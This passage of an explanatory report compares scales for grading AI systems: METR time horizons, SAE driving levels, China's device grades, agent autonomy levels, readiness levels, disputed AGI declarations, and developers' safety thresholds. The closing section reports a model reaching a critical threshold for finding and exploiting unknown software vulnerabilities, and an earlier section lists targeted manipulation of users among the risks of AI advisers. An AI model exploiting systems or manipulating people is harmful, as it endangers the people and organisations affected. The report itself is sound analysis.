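| 35% | 16 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours |
| 90% | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 2.4 minutes |

A company that could accept one failure in a hundred would trust this "8-hour" agent only with tasks of about two minutes. The 99% horizon in the last row is also the least reliable figure. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 80% horizon also depends on the slope. If β were 1.2, it would be about 3.6 hours, although the 50% horizon would still be 8 hours.

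When a model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length, its chance on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The November 2026 update

METR's original data showed that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) got the same result, 196 days, when it combined estimates from a newer set of tasks with the old estimates for the earliest models. METR thought the pace might have risen to a doubling every four months in 2024. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and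 colleagues published an update in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The update also included open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore have a long horizon on programming tasks and still fail at some of the work that METR's researchers do.

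### How accurate the human clock is

The time horizon measures AI capability in human working time, so errors in timing people become errors in the horizon. METR uses the geometric mean of the completion times from successful human attempts. In the data that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid measurements, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. The people METR times also lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on a project. METR therefore compares a 2-hour task with two hours' work by a new employee or freelancer, and warns that an experienced colleague might need less time.

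In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an 8-hour horizon could be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not test this.

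Equal increases in the horizon may also represent unequal progress. METR usually fits a curve in which each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the results of 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship could change shape again for tasks longer than those in the data.

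Finding out would be expensive, because having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and some attempts would fail.

### From software to other work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a horizon is meaningless unless the kind of work is specified.

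In some areas, human time may not measure difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that time was only weakly related to AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a later study that found the same across a broad range of economic tasks. The hospital's X-rays would probably have this problem, since a radiologist may spend a minute on an image whether a collapsed lung is obvious or easy to miss. Time can also overstate difficulty when a long task consists of many short ones. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they can be split up. Similarly, an eight-hour drive on a quiet motorway is mostly a series of easy decisions, while a difficult junction takes 20 seconds.

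Even in AI research, tests and daily work may give very different results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios fit METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks than on well-specified ones. They do not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, because Naam compared an estimate for one kind of task with results on another.

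### What each scale can predict

The scales answer different questions, and all of them depend on human choices at some point.

| Scale | Unit | What a score helps predict | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Expected reward, weighted towards simple environments | Average success across all computable environments | Choice of reference machine |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Actions relative to human players | How quickly a system learns small games with fixed rules | Baseline for each level |
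| Item response models | Arbitrary | Success on tasks whose difficulty is already known | Choice of tasks |
| Demand levels | Rubric levels | Success on a particular new question | Descriptions of abilities |
| Time horizon | Human working time | Success on self-contained software tasks of a given length | Timing of professionals |

None of these scales is ready to become a standard across domains as different as medical imaging, driving and language models. Universal intelligence cannot be computed, and ARC-AGI-3 tests one format that a leading model has already mastered. Time horizons work well for software, but each new field would need its own evidence that longer tasks are harder for AI. Demand levels look the most promising for a general-purpose assistant, because they can cover questions that nobody has tested yet. But none of the 16 scales that *Scales++* lists covers seeing an image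 or controlling a vehicle.

Item response models are the easiest to transfer, since they need only a table of successes and failures. A hospital could use one to place several X-ray classifiers and several thousand images on a common scale, and the shop could do the same with its assistants and customers' questions. However, some systems would have to take both tests to connect the two scales, and an X-ray classifier cannot answer customers' questions. An ability of 3 at the hospital therefore could not be compared with an ability of 3 at the shop.

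## Grades for products, autonomy and readiness

Car makers, phone makers and telecoms companies already assign levels to AI products, but these levels measure different things: how intelligent a product is, how much it does without a person, or how far its developers have got in turning an idea into something dependable. The same product can rate low on one of these and high on the others. A simple thermostat, for example, has almost no intelligence, but it runs the heating for years without help and is a mature product.

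### What separates the driving levels

SAE International, an engineering standards association, first issued its levels of driving automation in 2014, in J3016. It produced the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with ISO. This edition divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to events. A feature's level depends on who does each of these, who takes over when the feature can't continue, and whether it works only in certain conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather.

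| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial | Car | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional | Car | Car | Person, when the car asks | Limited |
| 4, High | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
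| 5, Full | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a typically skilled driver could manage |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the driver's job most. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road the whole time, even if the car lets them take their hands off the wheel. At Level 3 the person can do something else, but must be ready to take over. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop. A car that can usually pull over by itself, but not on a bridge without a hard shoulder, is still at Level 3.

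The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking.

### A division of work, not a mark for driving

SAE International describes its levels as "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively identify the level. Bad performance does not automatically change the level. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature still has the job of taking over, but is failing to do it. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even if a test driver supervises every trip.

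A higher level may therefore be technically easier to reach than a lower one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, since barriers keep out other traffic, while Level 3 driving on open roads in bad weather is much harder.

The level can even depend on how a person helps from a distance, though passengers might not notice the difference. Suppose a double-parked van blocks a driverless taxi's lane, and the taxi has to cross the centre line to pass. It is at Level 3 if someone in a control room steers it past the van by joystick, but at Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the taxi steers itself.

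The levels in J3016 have an order, because at each step the car takes over more of the driving or does it in more places. SAE International concludes that they are nominal, meaning names without a ranking. This is right about merit, since nothing in J3016 makes Level 4 "better" than Level 3.

### Criticisms of J3016

One complaint is that the scheme has no place for features that fall between two levels. Suppliers advertise "Level 2+" for systems that are more capable than ordinary Level 2 ones. Barbara Wendling, chair of the J3016 committee, replied in an interview published by SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), that "there are no in-betweens". Either the driver has to keep watching or not, and a driver still has to watch a car that drives itself except when it makes mistakes.

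The logic is sound, but it has not changed how companies market these systems. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, reports that the industry is now concentrating on Level 2+ systems that mimic Level 3 performance. The "Level 2+" label probably persists because buyers want to know how well a car drives, which J3016 doesn't cover. A separate score for driving quality would help them more than a fraction of a level.

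The interviewers also raised the public's confusion about the levels. Wendling answered that J3016 is an engineering standard, "not really aimed at the general public", and that SAE International had published a simplified version. This is hard to reconcile with the standard's guiding principles, which include being useful in law, the media and public discourse. Wendling also admitted that the designers had found no way to draw the task of watching and responding correctly, although drivers most need to understand that part of the scheme.

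Wendling conceded to critics who would divide the levels differently that J3016 is a convention and "could be other than it is", but argued that people couldn't have these disputes without its vocabulary. That is a good defence of having a common scheme, but not of these particular levels.

Manufacturers grade their own systems, which is a harder problem. Wendling expects legal liability and competitors to deter a company from calling a Level 2 feature Level 3. That may discourage exaggeration, but a company can also gain by claiming too low a level, because a Level 2 label leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. The standards bodies are working on a new edition. DIN, the German standards institute, lists August 2023 as the project's start date in its entry for *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

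### The same idea in communication networks

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, took a similar approach in Recommendation Y.3173, published in 2020. The recommendation divides the work of running networks, such as 5G mobile networks, into five parts. Four of them are needed if, for example, calls start to drop near a football stadium and a person or a system has to collect data on the traffic, analyse the cause, decide what to change and make the change. The fifth, demand mapping, is translating the operator's aims, such as "keep video calls smooth", into requirements for the network.

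People do all five tasks at level 0. At level 1, software helps to collect data and carry out changes. At level 2, it carries out changes alone and helps with analysis. At level 3, it also collects data alone and helps with decisions. At level 4, it handles analysis and decisions alone, but people still help to translate the aims. At level 5, software does all five tasks alone.

The ITU calls these "intelligence levels", but like the driving levels, they mostly describe how work is divided between people and the system. A network that runs itself on crude rules does more without people than one whose excellent software only advises engineers.

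### China's grades for phones and computers

China's device standard, GB/Z 177-2026, tries to grade intelligence. Three government bodies jointly published it on 8 May 2026, and SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* describes it as the country's first national series of its kind. Two parts set out general rules, and seven more cover phones and tablets, computers, televisions, glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones.

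CCID (2026), a research institute under China's industry ministry, explains that the standard covers five abilities: perception, cognition, execution, memory and learning. Testers assess what a device can do alone and what it can do with help from remote computers. Each level builds on the one below.

- **L1, response.** The device carries out preset commands, such as waking up when it hears its name.
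- **L2, tool.** It uses tools for specific tasks, but needs precise instructions.
- **L3, assistance.** It works out complicated requests, asks questions, splits a task into steps and remembers the user's preferences.
- **L4, collaboration.** Devices are to work together with more initiative, but the authorities have yet to set the requirements.

An L3 phone asked to arrange dinner near the cinema on Friday might ask which cinema, look for a restaurant that suits the owner's diet and add the booking to the calendar. Huxiu's *AI Agent 手机下半场，“国标”L3只是起点* (2026) reports that a phone must succeed on at least 80% of typical tasks to reach L3. The grade applies to one phone model with particular hardware and software, not to the brand.

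An earlier industry proposal included an L5, at which a device could place orders and pay without asking the user, according to Leitech, a Chinese technology publication. The final standard leaves it out because of the financial and security risks. L5 would also have mixed a scale of intelligence with a scale of permission. A phone that can fill in an order and wait for its owner to press "pay" needs permission to press the button itself, but little extra intelligence.

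### Whether the grades expose false labels

CCID says that from 2023, companies sold so many "AI phones" and "AI computers" that the terms lost much of their meaning. TMTPost's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* reports that China's standards administration wants the grades to help identify "pseudo-intelligent" products.

Testing could do this for a product that a company submits. But the standard is guidance, not a legal requirement, and Huxiu notes that the first results cover only devices that manufacturers chose to send in. The maker of a badly designed "AI" toy has no reason to submit it. The scheme can expose such products only indirectly, if shoppers come to expect a grade and distrust products without one. Leitech thinks this could happen, as it did with energy labels on household appliances.

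Government policy may speed this up. CCID suggests local authorities could vary trade-in subsidies by device grade, and SESEC expects a planned official product catalogue to give the standard informal power over the market. Both measures would also give companies more reason to design products around the test.

The first results came in July 2026. Caixin's *首批人工智能终端L3级认证结果公布 17家企业共66款产品获证* (2026) counts 66 products from 17 companies at L3. Leitech breaks these down into 41 computers, 11 mobile devices, nine televisions, three cockpits, one pair of glasses and one speaker, and concludes that computers are in the lead. But 37 of the 41 computers came from Lenovo, which sells many models. These counts don't show which kind of product is more likely to reach L3 unless we also know how many of each kind companies submitted.

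Leitech's own objection to the standard, that fixed levels favour familiar products, is more persuasive. Leitech argues that unusual products such as the Humane AI Pin, a screenless device worn on clothing, would barely reach L2. A low grade could then mean either that a product is poor or that the standard was not written with that kind of product in mind. Adding parts to the standard for new kinds of device would help, provided they come quickly.

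### Autonomy in general-purpose agents

A phone is a definite product, whereas a general-purpose agent may do tasks as different as drafting a letter and moving money. Two schemes grade how much such agents do without people. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, adds an autonomy axis, based on the AI's role, to its levels of performance and generality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role instead.

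| Level | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; a person does everything | No such level |
| 1 | Tool for routine subtasks | Operator, who directs the agent |
| 2 | Consultant, when a person asks | Collaborator, who shares planning and work |
| 3 | Equal collaborator | Consultant, whom the agent asks for advice |
| 4 | Expert that leads, with human guidance | Approver, who signs off risky steps |
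| 5 | Fully autonomous agent | Observer, who can watch and stop it |

The word "consultant" has opposite meanings in the two columns. At level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scheme, the person consults the AI, while at level 3 of the other scheme, the AI consults the person. A contract that specified "consultant-level autonomy" would be ambiguous unless it named the scheme.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's capability, so the levels on the user-role scale are not grades of intelligence. An AI model that could run the whole furniture shop is at level 1 if the manager uses it only for advice, because the manager still makes and carries out every decision. A thermostat, if the scale were stretched to cover it, would be at level 5, because its owner sets a temperature and leaves it alone.

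Morris and colleagues link capability and autonomy more closely. They think greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, meaning that people are likely to use the AI successfully in that role. They expect full autonomy to require at least a Virtuoso general system, and assume that such a system would know when to consult people. The advice-only model fits their scheme, because they stress that people may choose less autonomy than a system could handle, for example for safety or education. Their link is plausible for open-ended work, but the thermostat does not fit it, because a machine with almost no capability can do a narrow enough job alone.

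Neither scale measures danger. A faulty thermostat can let the pipes freeze, and a highly capable adviser with no access to the payment system might still persuade a manager to make a ruinous decision. Morris and colleagues list over-trust and targeted manipulation among the risks of the consultant role.

The user's official role may also differ from the real one. Suppose the shop's staff have to approve every refund above £200, and one employee approves 300 in an hour. That leaves 12 seconds for each, hardly enough to read the complaint, so the official approver is little more than an observer. SAE International would keep the designed role, as it does for the sleeping driver. An auditor would learn more from the share of refunds that staff query or reject, including a few deliberately wrong ones.

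### How mature a system is

Readiness levels grade a technology's maturity. NASA introduced nine technology readiness levels, from basic principles (1) to a system proven in operation (9). They suit AI less well, because an AI system that worked in the laboratory may deteriorate when its data change. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) reviews several adaptations. One, from defence research, adds minimum requirements for areas such as governance and data, and can give a commercially mature system the lowest grade.

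Vasquez and colleagues combine three earlier schemes into a nine-level scale. The level depends mainly on where developers have shown that the system works. Levels 1 to 4 run from an untested idea to components that work together under controlled conditions. Level 5 requires real, representative data, and level 6 requires a demonstration within a larger workflow. Level 7 is a pilot in actual use, level 8 is a complete and qualified system, and level 9 is sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance.

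Six possible weaknesses can then lower the grade. They concern the definition of the task, access to data, data quality, legal rights to the data, expert knowledge and the algorithm. Each receives a cap of 9 (no known problem), 6 or 4. The final level is at most

min(ℓ, c₁, …, c₆, ρ),

where ℓ is the level that the evidence supports and c₁ to c₆ are the caps. The last term, ρ, is 7 for a system in a regulated field without stated certification, and 9 otherwise.

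Suppose the hospital is piloting its X-ray classifier, so ℓ = 7. The software has no certificate yet, so ρ is also 7. If the developer's right to use the training images is unclear, that sets a cap of 4, and the final level is 4 however good the pilot's results are. The rule makes sense because greater accuracy can't solve the legal problem.

Vasquez and colleagues had language models apply the scale to ten graduate theses. One agent judged the evidence, and six others each looked for one kind of weakness. An ordinary program took the minimum, and a final agent could lower the result but not raise it. The average level was 4.5, compared with 6.2 when a single model applied an older AI version of NASA's scale in one pass. The single model placed six of the ten at level 7, which seems generous for student projects. The new method was stricter, but no experts had graded the theses, so the trial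 doesn't show whether it was also more accurate.

The method also neither raises nor lowers a grade for missing information. One thesis, on detecting tomatoes, dropped from 5 to 4 because its author reported that the validation data were unbalanced. The grade would have stayed at 5 if the author had not mentioned the problem. Vasquez and colleagues chose this rule to stop language models from inventing weaknesses, but once funding depends on the grade, it will reward people for leaving out problems. Funders could avoid this by requiring evidence on all six points.

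A new system is also not mature just because its parts are. The furniture shop may rent a model that thousands of companies already use, but its refund agent still needs its own grade.

### Whether level 3 means the same anywhere else

| Scheme | Meaning of level 3 |
|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | The car drives in set conditions, and a person takes over when asked |
| ITU-T Y.3173 | Software collects data and makes changes, and shares analysis and decisions with people |
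| GB/Z 177 | A device plans tasks with several steps and asks questions |
| *Levels of AGI*, performance | The system matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| *Levels of AGI*, autonomy | The AI is an equal collaborator |
| User-role levels | The agent leads and consults the user |
| Vasquez and colleagues | The method works on a benchmark or in a test environment |

These meanings have almost nothing in common, and confusing them could be dangerous. Gasgoo's *MIIT Releases National Standard for AI Terminal Intelligence Grading* reports that China's standard covers car cockpits. One car can therefore have an L3 cockpit and a Level 2 driving feature, and its owner might conclude from an "L3" badge that it is safe to look away from the road.

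SESEC explains that tests and thresholds vary with the device, so the number is not fully comparable even within the Chinese scheme. Other fields could not simply adopt the tests either, because a phone that fails one task in five is annoying, but a car that mishandled one junction in five would not be allowed on public roads.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a Level 5 car would probably count as Superhuman at driving on their own scale, because the public may not accept anything less. This is a prediction about public opinion and doesn't follow from J3016. Under J3016, Level 5 means only that the car can drive wherever a typically skilled person could, so a car that drove no better than an average person would qualify.

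### What could carry over from the driving scheme

Tao (2025) asks in *Levels of intelligence* whether the success of J3016 could lead to one scale for all AI, with labels like those for energy efficiency. J3016's level numbers will not transfer to other kinds of AI, but several of the rules behind them could.

The most useful practice is to state the conditions together with the level. SAE International admits that it combined two separate matters, the division of work and the conditions of use, for simplicity. Except at Levels 0 and 5, an accurate description of a feature therefore needs both the level and the conditions. The shop could likewise write that its agent settles refunds of up to £200 on orders less than 30 days old, and that staff decide all others. A new employee would learn far more from this than from "level 4 autonomy".

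Grading each feature instead of the whole product would also work in other areas. The same agent might issue small refunds on its own, need approval for large ones, and only give advice on legal threats, so each task should have its own level.

J3016 also requires designers to specify who acts when the system fails, and what a safe outcome is. A car can pull over, and a refund agent can leave the payment pending and alert staff. The X-ray classifier would have to send any image it fails to sort to a radiologist as urgent, because the image might otherwise wait overnight. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than before, so its designers would have to plan a way to undo the work.

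Only schemes that describe roles should assign levels by design intent. A manufacturer can decide that a driver must watch the road, but it cannot make a model an expert by intending it to be one, so claims about intelligence need tests. J3016 was possible because driving is a single job that engineers could divide into a few parts, and general-purpose agents have no such single job. A standards committee could divide up refund processing or X-ray sorting in the same way, but it would have to start again for each new kind of work.

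## Deciding whether a system has reached a level

To say that a model is an expert, generally intelligent, or dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, someone has to compare evidence with a definition.

A claim that a system has reached a level needs a definition of the level that was fixed before the results came in, evidence about that system rather than a related one, and a decision rule for how much evidence is enough. It also needs an agreed way to revise the definition, because a test that distinguished between systems in 2023 may no longer do so by 2026.

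People often leave out the rule for deciding whether a test result meets a level. Suppose a level called "reliable" requires a refund agent to succeed at least 90% of the time, and the agent settles 92 of 100 test cases correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 97%. The agent has reached the level if only the score counts, but not if testers must be confident that its true success rate is at least 90%. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into networks, a cautious rule would treat a system as having reached the level unless testers could show that it hadn't. With the same threshold and number of cases, a system that scored 86 would then count as having reached the level, because the interval around its score still includes 90%.

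### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met their definition. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on X without qualification.

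The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) disputes the AGI Society's finding that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition of AGI. It says Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, "systems generally smarter than humans". But Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes OpenAI's definition as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which would need a different test.

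Brockman's own words support the AGI Society. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". He expected a model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" around then, but said it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one, which is too loose a claim for any test of Astra to refute.

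According to Fox Business, Huang and Nvidia have defined AGI as a system that earns top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests in a range of fields. Testers could check, at least roughly, whether a system meets this definition, but Huang's post gave the number of Nvidia chips used in training instead of exam results.

This was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he considered AGI "already" achieved. He pointed then to the success of OpenClaw, an AI agent, according to TechSpot (2026). AGI could not have existed in March and then arrived in September unless the meaning of the term had changed.

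Some sceptics were no more precise. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he expected it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. One such failure would refute a claim that Astra matches all human abilities, but might not refute a claim that it can do most economically valuable work. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney applied OpenAI's own definitions and said they exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra. That is a fairer test, because OpenAI wrote the definitions before it had the model.

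### Which tests Astra had taken

The AGI Society's comparison, dated 10 September, lists direct results for Astra on several recent benchmarks. Besides the scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working from a command line) and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

These results show that Astra was much better at some kinds of work than others, but not whether it was AGI, because nobody had agreed what score on any of these benchmarks would qualify.

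For at least two older tests, the comparison relied on other models, and the society entered "Prior GPT evidence" next to both. One test was Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The other was the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers cannot explain from its design. Relying on earlier models assumes that a newer model keeps its predecessor's abilities. It usually will, but a developer might, for example, train a new model to be more open about being a machine, and it would then do worse at the Imitation Game.

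Astra had no direct results on some other dimensions, and some tests on the society's list need more than a language model. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which Astra could not attempt without a robot. Whether this counts against Astra depends on the definition used. It would not count under *Levels of AGI*, which excludes physical tasks.

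### The ten tasks in a bet

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus referred to a test he had devised with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

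In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage set out a bet dated 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks come in three grades of difficulty.

- **Ordinary adults:** follow the plot of a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours.
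- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Only six tasks are below the top grade, so a system needs at least two from the top grade to reach eight. Hardly anyone could do that. Marcus and Brundage say that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, but not that a general system must achieve them. A fail would therefore be weak evidence that a system is not AGI.

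The critic of a claim can pick a convenient definition as easily as the person making it. Forrester objects that several of the tasks in the bet look more like superintelligence, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then shifting the debate to the bet. The dates only partly support this, since the bet is older than the definition. But Marcus did have two tests to choose from once Astra was out, and he chose the one on which, as far as he knew, no AI had yet completed a single task. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, reproduces his remark to that effect.

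The bet has a clearer decision rule than either announcement. A panel acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will judge the results, and can take months if needed. The judges will ask whether a task is feasible at modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but may not use ten completely separate systems. A win for Brundage would therefore show what AI can be made to do, which might be more than Astra can do as sold to customers.

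Marcus and Brundage also publicly revised the test after a mathematician criticised the proof task. They limited the task to proofs that draw on existing libraries of formal mathematics, and defined success as converting 20 papers out of 20. This standard is strict, because a system with an independent 95% chance of converting each paper would convert all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The amendment still listed the amount of extra reading a proof may require as "TBA".

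### Criteria for judging a definition

Because there are so many definitions, it helps to ask which are suitable for settling a public dispute. Aguilera Briones rates definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria.

- **Operationalisability.** Can competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome?
- **Generality.** Does it fix a broad set of domains in advance, or require success in conditions the system was not prepared for?
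- **Explicitness on autonomy.** Does it specify whether a system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
- **Reference standard.** Does it make clear what the system has to match, such as a typical adult or an expert in the field?
- **Procedural stability.** Does the rule keep its meaning over time, with every change on record and applied only to later results?

A separate audit, which produces no rating, records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal against it, and who can change the rule.

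| Criterion | "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" | OpenAI's charter | *Levels of AGI* | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet and ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalisability | Partial | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Generality | Low | Partial | High | High | High |
| Autonomy | Low | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |
| Reference standard | Low | Partial | Partial | High | High |
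| Stability | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Aguilera Briones reconstructed the first definition from common usage. It has the worst ratings, and it also lets a developer announce success most easily, since whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the people in the comparison. Huang's post can't be rated this way because it contained no definition.

Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and assigned all these ratings, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other raters would agree. At least one rating is doubtful. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gets "high" for operationalisability because it builds on established human tests, although it has no fixed set of questions. Under Aguilera Briones's rules, a definition with that gap should get "partial".

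By the same rules, the Marcus–Brundage test would probably rate high on generality, because its ten tasks are varied and fixed in advance. It would get only "partial" for operationalisability, since judges may disagree about what counts as Pulitzer-calibre. But its governance is unusually good. Marcus owes $2,000 to charity if AI manages eight tasks, and Brundage owes $20,000 if it doesn't, so each would object if the other stretched the definition in his own favour.

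### Who gains from the verdict

Most definitions of AGI lack that safeguard. According to The Next Web, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's Texas data centre. Nvidia and Crusoe would both find it easier to attract customers or lenders if they had helped to create AGI. This does not make Huang's claim false, as The Next Web adds, but it is a reason to want evidence from somebody else. Investors seem to have been unmoved, since Roytburg (2026) set out to explain in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* why the market did not care.

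For several years, a declaration of AGI could also have changed OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Aguilera Briones describes three stages of this arrangement. From 2019, the terms reportedly let OpenAI make the initial decision about whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any declaration, and that Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights until the panel had done so. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

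Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. The panel gave some protection against both incentives, though outsiders could not read the whole contract or appeal. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, much less money depended on a declaration. The companies have not explained why they changed the terms.

Definitions sometimes need to change, so it is better to judge each system by the definition in force when its testing began than to ban revisions. If the definition changes before testing ends, publishing the result under both versions would let anyone see whether progress came from the system or from the wording.

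### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

The capability thresholds in developers' safety policies are narrower than definitions of AGI. Each describes something a model could do that would make severe harm more likely, so nobody has to decide whether the model is generally intelligent.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "high" and "critical", for each kind of risk it tracks. In the April 2025 version, a model at the high threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI has to put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the critical threshold could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI has to have adequate safeguards in place during development too.

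Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios describes that threshold as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing, gave a limited set of organisations access first, and restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

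This decision meets the conditions for a sound claim better than the AGI announcements did, because the threshold was specific and the evidence was about Astra itself. OpenAI reports that during one evaluation, the model found and used two vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers. In a test of working out what a program does without its source code, it solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two vulnerabilities do not prove that Astra could break into many well-protected systems, but they are close enough to proof to make caution reasonable.

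Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. They cover areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one, the company tightens security against theft and, before release, reviews a "safety case", a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

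Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to named capabilities. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It did this as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. According to Aguilera Briones, the current version of the policy adds risk reports, a public record of changes and the aim of having independent reviews.

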